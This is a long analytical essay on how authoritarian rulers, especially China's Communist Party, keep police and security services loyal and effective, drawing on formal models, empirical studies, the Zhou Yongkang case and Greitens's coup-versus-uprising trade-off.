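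Svolik finds that military intervention should be most common when the threat from the opposition is intermediate, and his data support this. When the threat is weak, police can deal with it and the ruler can keep the army too small to demand much. When it is very strong, the ruler gives the army what it wants, so officers have no need to intervene. In between, the army is strong enough to make demands and the ruler is tempted to resist them. Each puts pressure on the other, and the ruler sometimes goes too far, which turns capture into a coup.

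Military intervention in politics is common in some regions and rare in others. According to Svolik (2012), in *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Origins of Military Dictatorships*, the military was directly or indirectly involved in about 30 per cent of authoritarian governments between 1946 and 2008. Soldiers helped to install or remove roughly two of every three Latin American leaders in that period, while the communist governments of Eastern Europe kept firm control of their armies for most of their existence. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016) report in a review of formal models of dictatorship that almost half of all leadership changes in dictatorships over the same years involved the military.

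Such figures measure coups much better than capture, because an army that gets the budget and policies it wants without threatening anyone will not show up as having intervened.

### Politics and corruption in a security agency

In Dragu and Przeworski's model, a security agency that works to stop opponents from organising can misuse its budget by spending it on "politics" or "corruption". Politics means buying influence to gain a larger share of the benefits of power at the ruler's expense. Corruption, such as running protection rackets, makes the agency richer without reducing the ruler's share.

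The ruler has resources of 1. He puts *B* into the agency's budget, and the remaining 1 − *B* is what the regime has to enjoy. He also promises the agency a share *s* of that remainder. The agency spends *p* of its budget on repression and diverts the rest. The regime survives with probability *p*, and if it falls neither side gets anything. The agency's expected payoff is:

- if it diverts money to politics: *p* × (*s* + *B* − *p*) × (1 − *B*)
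- if it diverts money to corruption: *p* × [*s*(1 − *B*) + *r*(*B* − *p*)]

Here *r* is the return on corruption, or how much the agency gains from each unit that it diverts.

Considering politics alone, if the ruler gives the agency a budget of one third and no share of the benefits of power, the agency does best by spending half the budget on repression and half on gaining influence to take some of those benefits. The regime then survives with a probability of one sixth. If he instead offers the agency a one-third share of the benefits from the start, it has no reason to divert any of its budget, and the probability doubles to one third. Dragu and Przeworski's *Appendix for “Preventive Repression”* shows that this is the best he can do.

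When the agency can choose between politics and corruption, it compares the return on each. With a budget of one third, a diverted unit earns two thirds through politics, so corruption makes no difference until it earns more than that. Above that point, the ruler has to offer the agency more to keep it honest or give it less to steal, and he mostly gives it less to steal. If each diverted unit earns a full unit through corruption, he cuts the budget to a quarter. The regime's chance of survival is then only 25 per cent, and the ruler's expected payoff falls from 0.148 to 0.125.

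Dragu and Przeworski find that the agency also loses. Its payoff falls from 0.074 to 0.063 because the ruler gives it less money. The agency would promise not to steal, but the ruler has no reason to believe it. They conclude that opportunities for corruption weaken authoritarian rule more than political ambition in the security services does.

This result holds only when corruption is very profitable. By the same formulas, a ruler who could keep the agency out of politics entirely would do better with an agency tempted by mildly profitable corruption than with one tempted by politics. For instance, if each diverted unit earned half a unit, his payoff would be 0.167.

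The temptations of political ambition and corruption call for different remedies. A ruler can deal with ambition by giving security chiefs rank, seats on important bodies and a real share in the regime. To deal with corruption, he has to make it less profitable through audits, confiscation of property and investigators whom the police do not control. China uses all of these measures. If they fail, he can cut the security budget, but he will also get less repression.

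### Why a bigger budget can buy less protection

Real security services routinely steal, but the agency in Dragu and Przeworski's model steals nothing in equilibrium, because the ruler always gives it enough incentive to be honest. In Dragu and Gieczewski's model, the ruler can neither see the theft nor punish it, so only the fear of losing what it has stolen restrains the agency. If the regime falls, the agency loses some fraction of its loot and keeps the rest, perhaps because the money is abroad.

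An agency that would lose everything spends half its budget on security and steals the other half. It never spends the whole budget, because then it would have nothing to protect. An agency that would lose less spends less on security, and the ruler has to respond. The figures below come from the model's formulas, with the ruler's wealth set to 1 and the chance of survival assumed to equal the amount spent on security.

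| Share of loot lost if the regime falls | Budget | Spent on security | Stolen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.63 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| 60% | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.75 |

As the agency's fate becomes less tied to the ruler's, the ruler spends more on it and gets less in return. A small budget no longer persuades it to do anything, because it will defend the regime only if it has enough loot to lose. In this example, once the agency would lose half its loot or less if the regime fell, no budget the ruler can afford will persuade it.

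A police force that costs more than another because its government is richer is probably stronger, but one that costs more because its officers steal more is weaker. Dragu and Gieczewski suggest estimating strength from a country's wealth and lowering the estimate if the security budget looks unusually high, though they admit that a country may spend more because it faces more danger than its neighbours. In their model, nobody catches officers who steal, which is too pessimistic for China, where inspectors catch many.

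The model implies that keeping officials' fortunes at home would help. China moved in this direction in 2014, when the Party barred "naked officials", whose spouses and children have settled abroad, from promotion to many posts. Such rules also make desertion less likely. A police chief with a house in Vancouver loses less if the regime falls, so he has less reason to spend his budget honestly now or to defend the regime later. Bringing his family and money home partly solves both problems, although it also gives him more to gain from influencing policy in Beijing.

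### The failure that fits China's police

Capture is the most likely failure for a civilian police force inside a ruling party. A police commander who joined a coup would probably do so as the ally of a faction backed by the guards or the army.

Capture does not require such allies, because a police chief can sell protection, promotions and dropped investigations on his own, and secrecy protects him as well as the state. The most famous case is Zhou Yongkang, who led the political-legal system until 2012 and later received a life sentence for crimes that included bribery. Police also have some of the bargaining power that Svolik finds in armies, though mostly at lower levels of government. Beijing can send in the army if the police fail, but a county Party secretary whose career depends on a quiet county cannot, so the secretary has good reason to keep the police chief happy.

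Desertion is harder to judge. Paine extends his model to secret police who work to prevent uprisings, and finds that the choice between ruler and agent stays the same. He gets this result partly by choosing assumptions that make the two problems mathematically equivalent, so it shows only that the argument can apply to police. If it does apply, it does so unevenly. Officers in the political security units could expect a new government to dismiss or prosecute them. Traffic police and ordinary detectives could expect to keep their jobs, because every government needs them. They have the least reason to fight for the Party, yet the political units depend on them for routine surveillance.

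These officers can also fail the ruler without refusing an order. An officer who is supposed to visit a list of troublemakers every week can stay at the station and fill in the forms as if the visits had happened.

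## Buying the loyalty of police chiefs with rank and money

An officer who fakes his rounds loses little if the regime falls, so one remedy is to give him more to lose. When crowds demanded the resignation of Georgia's president, Eduard Shevardnadze, in 2003, his police, who had not been paid for three months, did not crack down. In *Coercive capacity and the durability of the Chinese communist state* (2014), the political scientist Yuhua Wang contrasts them with the police in China, where the Party has used rank and privileges to tie police chiefs to itself.

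Rank gives a police chief more reason than cash does to defend the regime, because he can move money abroad, whereas his Party rank is worth nothing once the Party has gone. But rank ties him to the Party rather than to its current leader. He would lose a high post in a revolution, but might keep it, or get a better one, if a rival replaced the general secretary. So rank should protect a ruler much better against desertion during a revolt than against a plot inside the elite. A high post also gives the chief power over budgets and appointments, which he can use for his own benefit.

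### What a seat on the leadership team brings

Each Chinese province has a leadership team made up of the Party standing committee and the leading Party group in the government. A provincial police chief is formally one grade too junior to join. The heads of the provincial court and procuratorate have the necessary grade but rarely get in.

Wang (2014), in *Empowering the Police*, collected the biographies of provincial police chiefs from 1992 to 2012 to see which of them had seats in the provincial leadership. More than half did before 2005. The share jumped that year and had passed 90 per cent by March 2012. Members of the leadership get higher salaries, better pensions, bodyguards, first-class air travel and VIP rooms in hospitals. They also attend the meetings that decide the province's budgets and appointments. Other officials cannot attend, even when the meeting is about their own department.

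Wang interviewed a county police chief who had asked for another 500,000 yuan a year soon after taking the job in 2007. The county head refused. A year later the chief joined the county's standing committee and became head of its political-legal committee. He asked again, this time at a Party committee meeting, and got 790,000 yuan a year.

Dui Hua, an American human rights foundation, points out that the Party more often put a politician already in the leadership group in charge of the police than rewarded a police officer with a seat. Many of these chiefs knew little about law enforcement and spent much of their time in meetings. Such an appointment looks more like a way to supervise the police than to buy their loyalty. Wang describes the other route, in which a chief serves for a few years and is then promoted, as Xinjiang's was in 2011 after two years in office.

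### How much a seat was worth to the police

Wang then tested whether police forces got more money when their chief had a seat, using data from 14 provinces from 1995 to 2006. Wang measured the police's share of all government spending in the province, which averaged 4.3 per cent. The regression related this share to the previous year's share and to whether the chief had held a seat the year before, with controls including government revenue, economic growth, population and the number of court cases.

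A seat was associated with an extra 0.22 percentage points of the budget, equivalent to 259 million yuan in Beijing in 2006. When Wang also accounted for changes that affected every province in the same year, the estimate fell to 0.145 points. If seats made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 6 per cent of the time.

These single-year effects build up because each budget starts from the last one. In the first version of the regression, 62.8 per cent of one year's share carries over to the next, so a chief who kept his seat indefinitely would eventually raise the share by 0.22 ÷ (1 − 0.628), or 0.59 percentage points. The second version gives 0.57. Either is about 13 or 14 per cent of the average police share, which is a useful gain for a police force but a small part of the provincial budget.

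Higher posts were also associated with more money. Wang ranked the chiefs' other positions from 0, for none, to 5, for a deputy Party secretary who also headed the political-legal committee. Each step up this scale was associated with an extra 0.04 or 0.05 points. Only Chen Shaoji of Guangdong reached the top, holding all three posts from 1998 to 2000.

It is hard to be sure that the seats caused the extra funding. Beijing, Shanghai and three other provinces in the sample always had their police chief on the team, and the Party would probably spend heavily on policing the capital whoever ran its police. Wang did not control for fixed differences between provinces, because doing so would make it impossible to estimate the effect of a seat that never changes. Provincial protest figures are secret, so Wang used rough substitutes such as court cases. The provincial spending data also cover every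 level of government, although only the provincial chief holds the seat. Wang argues that promotions spread downwards, as in Jiangsu, where city police chiefs became deputy mayors after their provincial superior was promoted.

A larger gap is that Wang measures money and rank but not loyalty. China's police obeyed throughout these years, whether or not their chiefs had seats, so the data cannot show whether the seats made them more obedient. The data are better evidence that a chief with a seat can bargain for more, which is a drawback of using seats to buy loyalty.

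### How police chiefs rose after 1989

*The Rise of the Chinese Security State* (Wang and Minzner 2015) extended the data back to 1978 and added the heads of courts, procuratorates and political-legal committees. In the 1980s, a court president or chief prosecutor was as likely as a police chief to head a province's political-legal committee. From the early 1990s, police chiefs took over many of these posts, and the number of judges and prosecutors in them fell almost to zero.

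Wang and Minzner trace the change to the leadership's response to the Tiananmen protests and the collapse of communist rule in Eastern Europe. In January 1991 Qiao Shi, who then ran the political-legal system, told provincial security leaders to rely less on short, harsh campaigns against crime and more on a permanent effort involving schools, employers and ordinary government offices. Within weeks the central leadership issued an order to do this. It also made public order a target with a veto, meaning that a local leader who missed it could lose credit for everything else, including economic growth. This gave Party secretaries good reason to include police chiefs in their decision-making.

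In 2003 the Central Committee told provinces, cities and counties that they could gradually appoint police chiefs to their standing committees or make them deputy heads of government. Wang says Zhou Yongkang, then minister of public security, pushed for the change. But Wang and Minzner caution against attributing the rise of the police to Zhou alone, because police chiefs had been gaining status relative to judges for a decade, and two of Zhou's predecessors as head of the political-legal system had also sat on the Politburo Standing Committee.

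Wang thinks the obvious purpose of the 2003 decision was to keep the police loyal if people revolted. In the passages Wang quotes, the Central Committee does not quite say this. It wrote about protests, crime, the internet and Western subversion, and about making sure the police carried out Party policy. It may simply have wanted police chiefs who could get other departments to cooperate. Both motives lead to the same promotions, so we cannot tell from the promotions which mattered more.

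### What the spending figures support

Official spending on domestic security overtook defence spending in 2011. In *Rethinking China's Coercive Capacity* (2017), Sheena Greitens examined the figures for 1992 to 2012 and found that they do not show the Chinese state to be unusually insecure, as some commentators thought, or unusually strong, as others did. She argues that the total means little without knowing how the money is spent and how large a threat the state faces. The threat was growing. Wang cites counts of "mass incidents", a Chinese term for protests and riots, that rose from about 8,700 in 1993 to more than 58,000 in 2003.

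Total spending on domestic security also grew largely because the whole budget did. Domestic security took 5.6 per cent of government spending in 2012 and 5.5 per cent in 2022, by official figures. These figures are consistent with Wang's estimate, since a well-placed chief could win a slightly larger share for one province's police without noticeably changing the national share. But they weaken the argument in Wang's companion article, which treats extra police funding as a sign of greater power to coerce. In Dragu and Gieczewski's model, a corrupt force can cost more while providing less protection.

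### Police chiefs in charge of the courts

Wang's study covers only the budget, but a police chief who also headed the political-legal committee supervised the judges and prosecutors who were supposed to check his officers. Miao, Zeng and Zhang (2025), in *Does Political Power Concentration Kill Private Investment?*, studied Chinese cities that combined the two posts. Fewer than 8 per cent of cities did so before 2002, compared with 42 per cent by 2011.

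Miao and colleagues compared changes in these cities with changes in cities that kept the posts separate. After the posts merged, the police issued about 25 per cent more fines to local businesses, suspended more firms and revoked more licences.

More fines might just mean better policing, so Miao and colleagues looked at what happened when businesses challenged police penalties in court. The success rate of appeals to higher courts, which the city police chief did not supervise, rose by about 8 percentage points, but the success rate in the city's own courts did not rise. This suggests that the police were imposing more penalties they could not justify and that local judges were upholding them. The evidence on appeals is weaker than that on fines because it comes from about 1,900 cases over twenty years.

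Miao and colleagues report that private firms cut investment by 10.2 per cent after the posts merged, apparently in response. Buying loyalty in this way also reduces growth, a loss that does not appear in the security budget.

In 2010 Wu Xiaoling, a member of the national legislature, called for an end to "putting the monitored in charge of the monitors". Soon afterwards, according to Dui Hua, the Party's personnel department barred provincial police chiefs from heading political-legal committees, and 22 of 31 provinces had complied by late October 2011. The same order kept police chiefs in the leadership group, so the Party tried to take back the committee post, the most dangerous part of the reward, while leaving the chiefs their rank and privileges.

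### What the court found against Zhou Yongkang

Zhou gained more from the rise of the police than anyone else. He had been an oil executive and the Party secretary of Sichuan before he became minister of public security in 2002. From 2007 to 2012 he led the political-legal system as a member of the nine-man Politburo Standing Committee, the largest reward a security chief could get short of becoming the country's leader.

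On 11 June 2015 a court in Tianjin sentenced him to life in prison. China Daily's *Zhou Yongkang sentenced to life imprisonment* (2015) summarises the judgment, which had three parts:

- **Bribery.** Zhou and his family took about 130 million yuan. He personally accepted only 731,100 yuan of it, from Jiang Jiemin, a former head of the state oil company. His wife and son took the rest, and the court accepted that he learned of it afterwards.
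- **Abuse of power.** Zhou had Jiang and a Sichuan official help other people's businesses, which made about 2.14 billion yuan illegally and cost the state 1.49 billion.
- **Leaking state secrets.** He gave six classified documents to Cao Yongzheng, who had no right to see them.

The life sentence was for bribery. Zhou also got seven years for abuse of power and four for the leak, according to the South China Morning Post's *China ex-security chief Zhou Yongkang sentenced to life in prison*. The court said the leak had not had very serious consequences. Zhou pleaded guilty and did not appeal. The same article says Chinese media described Cao as a master of *qigong*, a traditional breathing and meditation practice.

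The judgment contains nothing about a coup and surprisingly little about policing. None of the five people who, according to the court, benefited from Zhou's favours was a police officer. Three were from the oil industry, one was a Sichuan businessman and one was a former mayor.

### The claims of a plot

Rumours that Zhou and his ally Bo Xilai had attempted a coup go back to March 2012, when Bo lost his post as Party secretary of Chongqing. Nobody has confirmed them, and a court jailed Bo in 2013 for bribery, embezzlement and abuse of power.

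The first official hint came in March 2015, when the Supreme People's Court accused both men of "non-organizational political activities" without explaining the phrase. Radio Free Asia's *China Accuses Former Security Chief, Jailed Chongqing Boss of Unofficial Political Activity* said the phrase apparently referred to the coup rumours. But Xinhua's *SPC uses novel rhetoric in new corruption allegations* (2015) reported that analysts were guessing at its meaning and that a professor at the Central Party School had never come across it. Party penalties for "non-organizational activities" range from a serious warning to expulsion, which would be mild for an attempted coup. Prosecutors left the accusation out of the indictment a few weeks later.

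Xi Jinping himself used stronger language in a speech to discipline inspectors in January 2015. He named five fallen officials, including Zhou and Bo, and said that some had "carried out political plot activities behind the party's back", as translated in The Week's *New book hints that Chinese President Xi Jinping fended off a coup*. The remarks appeared in a book a year later, and several Chinese analysts told Tatlow that they were code for a coup attempt (*In Book, Xi Jinping Taints Ousted Rivals With Talk of Plots*, 2016). Huang's *Chinese president accuses fallen top officials of ‘political conspiracies’* reports that by October 2016 Xi was saying all five had taken part in political conspiracies.

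Liu Shiyu, the head of China's securities regulator, made the bluntest accusation at the Party congress in October 2017. South China Morning Post's *Coup plotters foiled* quotes him as saying that the five, and a sixth official who had fallen from power that year, "plotted to usurp the party's leadership and seize state power". Business Standard noted that it was unclear whether he meant one plot or several.

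The accusation grew from "some" to "all" and from five men to six, but none of these statements includes a date, a meeting, a military unit or a witness. A securities regulator also had no obvious way of knowing about a coup.

A plot is conceivable, given the posts these men had held. Zhou had run the police, Xu Caihou and Guo Boxiong had been the country's most senior generals, and Ling Jihua had headed the Party's General Office, which oversees the leaders' bodyguards. Between them they had once controlled most of what a coup in Beijing would need, but there is no public evidence that they used it together.

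The timing of Zhou's fall makes a plot in March 2012 less likely. He stayed on the Politburo Standing Committee until he retired that November, and the authorities did not announce an investigation until July 2014. If his colleagues had believed that the head of the police had tried to overthrow them, leaving him in office for eight months would have been reckless, unless they had quietly taken away his powers. The court's silence about a plot is weaker evidence against one, because the Party might prefer to hide a real plot rather than admit how divided its leaders had been. The public evidence for a coup attempt is weak, but it does not rule one out.

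### Rival, thief or plotter

Capture fits the known facts best. Zhou's family grew rich through his position, and he confessed to using it to help other people's businesses. But he was a powerful politician with friends in oil and Sichuan, and the judgment does not show that he sold police protection. Outsiders also cannot check the judgment, because the trial was closed and the court answers to the Party. Miao and colleagues' evidence from the cities is a better guide to what police do with extra power, because it doesn't depend on what the leadership chose to say about Zhou after his defeat.

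Zhou probably fell when he did for political reasons. Investigators detained dozens of his associates from the oil industry, the security services and Sichuan, which broke up a network that Xi did not control. Miller's *The Trouble with Factions* describes a commentary that cast Zhou as the core of a "petroleum gang". Xi had an interest in making his rivals look like traitors as well as thieves. That is a reason to distrust the talk of plots, but it does not show that the bribes were invented.

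Zhou's case gives mixed support for buying loyalty with rank and money. Nothing in the public record suggests that he ever hesitated to suppress protest, so his stake in the regime may have discouraged desertion. But his position also gave him far more favours to trade, and his stake in the regime did not stop him from using his office to enrich others. His position also made him hard to remove. He was the most senior official to stand trial for corruption in decades, and the leadership moved against him openly only after he had given up the posts it had used to reward him.

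## Dividing the forces or uniting them under one command

A ruler who cannot buy a security chief's loyalty can try to make sure that no chief commands enough people to be dangerous. Rulers usually do this by splitting policing, intelligence and their own protection among rival services that watch one another. This makes plots harder to organize, but rival services are worse than a unified one at keeping track of the public.

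### The coup-or-uprising trade-off

*Dictators and their Secret Police* (Greitens, 2016) argues that forces designed to prevent coups are poorly suited to managing the public, and vice versa. Greitens calls this the "coercive dilemma". The dilemma depends on how fragmented and how exclusive the security services are. Services are fragmented when several of them do overlapping work and none has the authority to coordinate the others. They are exclusive when they recruit from a narrow group, such as an ethnic group, a region or a class, depending on what divides the country.

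Both features help against coups. A plotter in a fragmented system has to win over or get past several services that would gain from exposing him, and officers from the ruler's own group have less reason to join him. But the same features make a revolt harder to prevent:

1. Rival services hide information from one another and spend time reporting on each other, so nobody has a full picture of the opposition.
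2. Officers from a narrow group have few friends or relatives among the people they watch, and hear less from them.
3. Without good intelligence, the services cannot pick out organisers early, so they punish whole groups or wait until a crowd is in the street.
4. Competing services use violence to impress the ruler, and their officers pay little social price for hurting outsiders.

A unified service that recruits widely has the opposite strengths. It hears about opposition early and can threaten or arrest a few organisers before they attract a following. Greitens therefore expects the rulers who most fear the public to use the least violence against it, whereas earlier theories mostly predicted that repression would rise with the threat. A less violent regime may still restrict freedom through close surveillance. By her estimates, East Germany had one secret police officer or informant for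 every 67 people, while Saddam Hussein's much bloodier regime in Iraq had one internal security officer for every 5,090.

In a reply to critics in Feaver, Brooks and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 26* (2019), Greitens explained that rulers reorganise their services in roughly their first three years, when they are strong enough to do it. After that, the service chiefs can defend their positions. A ruler who at first feared a coup will then keep hearing about plots, because his services look for little else, and may learn too late that the public has become the greater danger.

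### Taiwan, the Philippines and South Korea

Chiang Kai-shek had competing intelligence services when he ruled mainland China. According to Kevin Luo and Adam Casey in Sino-NK's *A Roundtable Review of Dictators and their Secret Police* (2017), he changed this after he lost the civil war and retreated to Taiwan, where ethnic tension made the local population his main worry. His troops had bloodily put down a revolt there in 1947. He eliminated his chief rivals early, and from 1955 a National Security Bureau coordinated the services. Taiwan eventually had one security officer for every 132 people. State violence was high in the early years and then fell, as Greitens's theory predicts. Van Jackson, one of her reviewers, suggests that fear of an effective police force may also have deterred people from organising. Greitens agrees and thinks deterrence and better intelligence worked together.

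Ferdinand Marcos's diary from April 1972, five months before he declared martial law in the Philippines, suggests that he was especially worried about a coup. He divided security work among the presidential guard, the constabulary, military intelligence and a national intelligence authority, and put none of them in charge. He also assigned about a third of the armed forces to presidential security, which kept those troops from fighting the insurgency or doing ordinary police work. The country had one police officer for every 492 people in the mid-1970s and one for every 1,120 by the 1980s. State violence rose over the course of his rule.

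These precautions did not keep Marcos in power. In February 1986 two senior security figures, Juan Ponce Enrile and Fidel Ramos, attempted a coup. It failed, but it split the armed forces and set off a new wave of protest, and Marcos left the country.

Greitens compares two South Korean rulers to show that what a ruler fears shapes how he organises his security forces. Park Chung-hee, who took power in a coup in 1961, feared other officers and divided security work among the Korean Central Intelligence Agency (KCIA), an army security command, a presidential guard and the capital's garrison. Chun Doo-hwan, who followed him, was more afraid of mass protest, and his Defense Security Command coordinated the other services.

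The Korean evidence on violence is harder to interpret. Chun's troops killed well over a hundred people in the city of Gwangju in May 1980. The massacre does not refute the theory, because he was still consolidating power and had not had time to rebuild the services, but Chun's record depends heavily on whether Gwangju is counted. Darcie Draudt, another contributor to Sino-NK, notes that Park also had economic success and public support that Chun lacked. The two men faced different opponents partly because they led different kinds of regime.

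### Do rulers have to choose?

Several reviewers thought Greitens made the choice too stark. Risa Brooks cites Hosni Mubarak, who avoided a coup in Egypt for three decades by striking a bargain with the army, without fragmenting his forces. Ruling parties in some communist states in Eastern Europe also kept centralised forces loyal by monitoring them closely. Luo and Casey make a similar point about regimes that came to power through revolution.

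Greitens replies that her claim is about averages. In the cases she has seen, rulers who use money or party control to prevent coups usually also divide their forces. She admits that this is an intuition and that nobody has the cross-national data to test it. Brooks's examples still weaken the theory for China, because they come from the kind of regime most like China's.

Brooks also sees a danger of circular reasoning. If a ruling party has found a good way to prevent coups, its leader will not seem worried about them. A researcher will then record a low threat of a coup and conclude that the leader could safely have a unified police force because the threat was low, when the party's control may have kept it low.

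Joseph Wright argues that security chiefs can fight back when a ruler reorganises them. He cites Jun Koga Sudduth's finding that rulers take precautions against coups when the risk is low, because doing so when it is high may provoke one. Marcos had begun to narrow the top ranks of his services before he wrote the worried diary entry of 1972, so the reorganisation may have helped to create the threat. Greitens replies that Marcos was still an elected president then and had fewer tools, and that Sudduth also finds rulers acting in their first three years. Wright and Greitens agree about when rulers act, but disagree about whether they do so out of fear or because they have the opportunity.

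Wright found the labels hard to apply too. Seven intelligence agencies reported on a single South Korean campus under Park, which looks like fragmentation. Greitens counts it as evidence of thorough surveillance, because the KCIA had authority over all seven. Yet she also lists Park's system as fragmented, with no coordinating authority. Both descriptions could be true at different times in his eighteen years in power, but then a single label for the whole regime is misleading.

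Jasen Castillo questions treating coups and popular uprisings as separate threats. A popular uprising rarely succeeds unless the armed forces at least tolerate it, so a ruler has to keep them loyal whichever danger worries him more. The fall of Marcos, which combined a failed coup with mass protest, supports Castillo's point.

### Two statistical tests

Greitens's theory makes one claim about how rulers organise their services and another about the violence that follows. Mehrl and Choulis (2023), in *Secret Police Organizations and State Repression*, provide evidence on the second claim. They recorded which non-democracies had a secret police between 1950 and 2018 and compared this with a score for how far each government respected people's physical safety. Countries scored 0.35 to 0.49 points lower when they had a secret police. The larger figure is nearly half of the typical variation between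 observations.

Mehrl and Choulis found that the presence of a secret police force was associated with significantly more violence where it had two or more paramilitary rivals, but they found no clear difference where it had one or none. This fits the idea that rival services use violence to prove their worth, though the correlation does not establish that rivalry causes the violence. The data cover the number of rivals but not whether anyone coordinates them.

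The best evidence for the first claim is a 2025 study by Mehrl and colleagues of why autocrats set up a secret police. Their 3,759 yearly observations from 120 autocracies include 31 cases in which a secret police began, or fewer than one per hundred observations. They used the LASSO to select from 44 possible predictors, each measured a year earlier. This method discards weak predictors by penalising a model for the size of its estimated effects.

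To set the penalty, Mehrl and colleagues split the data into three parts and repeatedly fitted the model on two and tested it on the third. They spread the 31 cases evenly across the parts so that no part would have too few. They filled gaps in the data in five ways and kept only the variables that the model selected in at least three of the five datasets. A second selection method produced a similar list.

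The list included protest and organised opposition, but not domestic coup attempts. When Mehrl and colleagues applied the same variables to the creation of rival paramilitary forces, the relationships with protest, national income and military spending were reversed. Rulers therefore seem to create secret police and rival paramilitary forces in different circumstances, as Greitens would expect.

The evidence is weaker than the list suggests. In the final model, only military spending and the ruler's personal power are statistically significant by the usual standard. Protest is not, since chance alone would produce an estimate at least that large more than one time in ten if protest had no effect. A new secret police can also fragment a system by adding a rival to the existing services, so creating one does not show that the ruler has chosen to unite the forces.

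### Competence against control in Poland and East Germany

Poland's communist leaders had good reason to fear the public in 1956, when workers revolted in Poznań. Under Greitens's theory, they would have strengthened their secret police, but they cut its staff and its network of informants. Henry Thomson's explanation in *The Authoritarian Governor’s Dilemma* is that a more competent secret police is harder to control, so leaders who distrust its officers may prefer a weaker one.

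Władysław Gomułka, who became Poland's leader that October, had good reason to distrust the secret police, which had held him prisoner from 1951 to 1954 and had also persecuted many of his allies. In East Germany, Walter Ulbricht stayed in power after Stalin's death in 1953 and survived an uprising that June. He and the Stasi's senior officers still wanted the same things, so he let the agency grow.

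Poland's weaker security service was less able to stop opposition from forming, and the government resorted to force once people were protesting. In December 1970, soldiers and police killed more than forty people during protests in Poland's Baltic ports. East Germany had no comparable killing of demonstrators after 1953.

Thomson develops the comparison in *Watching the Watchers* (2024). The two secret police forces had followed similar paths before 1953, and Thomson treats the later change of leadership in Poland as a matter of chance. The book then compares six communist countries before and after Stalin's death. According to von Kumberg's review (2024), which has the same title, where new leaders replaced the Stalinists, secret police chiefs lost their jobs sooner and the number of officers and informants fell. This happened in Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia, while East Germany, Romania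 and Bulgaria kept large forces.

Chance played a part in Poland, because the Stalinist leader, Bolesław Bierut, died suddenly in March 1956. Edward Ochab succeeded him and gave way to Gomułka in October. But the government had already abolished its security ministry in December 1954, after a senior officer, Józef Światło, defected and described its crimes on Western radio. Unrest also helped bring Gomułka back. The decline of the secret police was therefore partly a cause of the change of leadership as well as a result of it.

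Even so, the comparison adds an idea missing from Greitens's theory, that a leader's fear of the public may matter less than the leader's trust in the people who would carry out the repression.

### China's chain of command since 2012

Xi Jinping faced a problem similar to Gomułka's when he became general secretary in November 2012. He inherited a powerful police system from Zhou Yongkang, whom he did not trust. Unlike Gomułka, he kept it strong and changed who commanded it.

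Zhou's successor as head of the political-legal commission, Meng Jianzhu, joined the Politburo but not its Standing Committee. Greitens (2023) points out in *New Leaders in “National” Security after China’s 20th Party Congress* that the post's rank has varied a good deal, and that Luo Gan, who held it before Zhou, reached the Standing Committee only in his second term. The change divided power at the top, because the head of the discipline inspectors kept a seat there and now outranked the head of the political-legal system. The Party also divided power at lower levels by gradually ending the practice of letting one person run both a local political-legal committee and the local police. Xi may not deserve all the credit, since the outgoing leadership helped settle the new line-up.

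**The National Security Commission.** Xi's two predecessors wanted a body to coordinate the army, the police and the diplomats in a crisis. *Large and In Charge* (Saunders and Wuthnow 2019) says they failed to create one partly because the army would not share information with civilians. Xi created the commission in 2013, and it unites the security chiefs at the top. His close aide Ding Xuexiang ran its office, and Chen Wenqing was a deputy there while he was minister of state security. One level down, the commission divides the forces, because it overlaps with the political-legal commission and gives the security chiefs a second coordinating body to satisfy.

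Until the end of 2017, the People's Armed Police answered to both the civilian government and the Central Military Commission, and the minister of public security held the post of First Political Commissar in the force. On 1 January 2018, the Party put it under the Military Commission alone. This united the country's main armed units in one chain of command under Xi, but it also separated the regular police from the force they would need in a large riot. Provincial leaders can no longer treat the local armed police as partly their own, which makes a revolt by those leaders against Beijing less likely but may slow the response to a popular uprising.

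In January 2019 the Party issued regulations requiring political-legal agencies to report major matters and ask for instructions. Pei writes in China Leadership Monitor that the regulations formalised existing practice and cemented the Party's supremacy. A reorganisation in 2018 had already merged separate central offices for stability maintenance and for the suppression of banned religious groups into the political-legal commission. Pei thinks this simplified the commission's structure more than it strengthened the commission, because those offices were already inside it and had the same staff. Both measures centralise coordination but leave daily command with the agencies.

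**The 2022 Party Congress.** The three previous heads of the political-legal commission had all been ministers of public security. Chen Wenqing, who took over in 2022, came from state security, and Liu Jinguo, a former police official, rose among the inspectors. These appointments unite the services in one respect, because officials with ties to Xi or a record of carrying out his policies now hold the main posts, and several have worked in more than one service. They also divide power, since an outsider now supervises the police. An official who has worked in three services can coordinate them more easily, but his friendships in all three also weaken that division.

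Xi made several of these changes long after his first three years in power, by which time Greitens would expect the service chiefs to be able to resist. Either autocrats can make such changes for longer than she thought, or Xi's position kept getting stronger.

### Does China escape the trade-off?

These changes suggest that the Party may avoid the trade-off by coordinating the work of different agencies while keeping its armed units under separate commands. Its committees bring police, state security, courts and local officials together to watch the public. The police, the army and the leaders' bodyguards still have separate commands, and the inspectors watch all three.

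This is plausible because stopping a strike and arresting a national leader take different people. Finding a strike's organiser takes informants and shared files. Arresting a national leader takes a small armed group with access to the leadership compound, as it did in 1976. The Party can therefore let the police and state security share what they know about strikers without giving either control of the bodyguards. By Greitens's definition, China's domestic police work is unified because one body coordinates it. Luo and Casey see the expected result of unified policing in how officials police selectively and use protesters' relatives and friends to persuade them to go home.

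The armed police don't fit this explanation well. The police ministry shared command of this large paramilitary force for more than thirty years before 2018, and no minister used it to seize power. Divided command may therefore matter less than the Party's presence inside every service. Brooks explains the loyalty of forces in Eastern Europe by the same kind of party presence. Chiang's party also put political commissars into its forces in Taiwan, where the security services were unified.

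But Party control from within has a poor record in the Chinese army. Saunders and Wuthnow describe a system of political commissars, Party committees and discipline inspectors meant to keep officers honest. These overseers were all army officers, and some took part in selling promotions. By 2012 corruption had spread through the ranks.

Dividing the army from the civilian leadership also has drawbacks for China. Only the chairman of the Military Commission connected the two, so civilian leaders knew little about what the army was doing. When the army destroyed a satellite in a test in January 2007, the foreign reaction seems to have surprised Hu Jintao, then the chairman. Four years later the army flew a new stealth fighter during a visit by the American defence secretary, and Hu appears not to have known the timing. This division might also delay a leader in learning of a mutiny.

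Xinjiang is a problem for the other half of the explanation. From 2017 the authorities there detained perhaps a million people, mostly Uyghurs and other Muslims, many of them for ordinary religious practice or for having relatives abroad. The police had abundant data and coordinated closely, yet the repression was sweeping. Greitens limits her theory to everyday repression and excludes government campaigns to remake society. Xinjiang may be one of these campaigns. If so, unified police forces use less violence only when their leaders want less.

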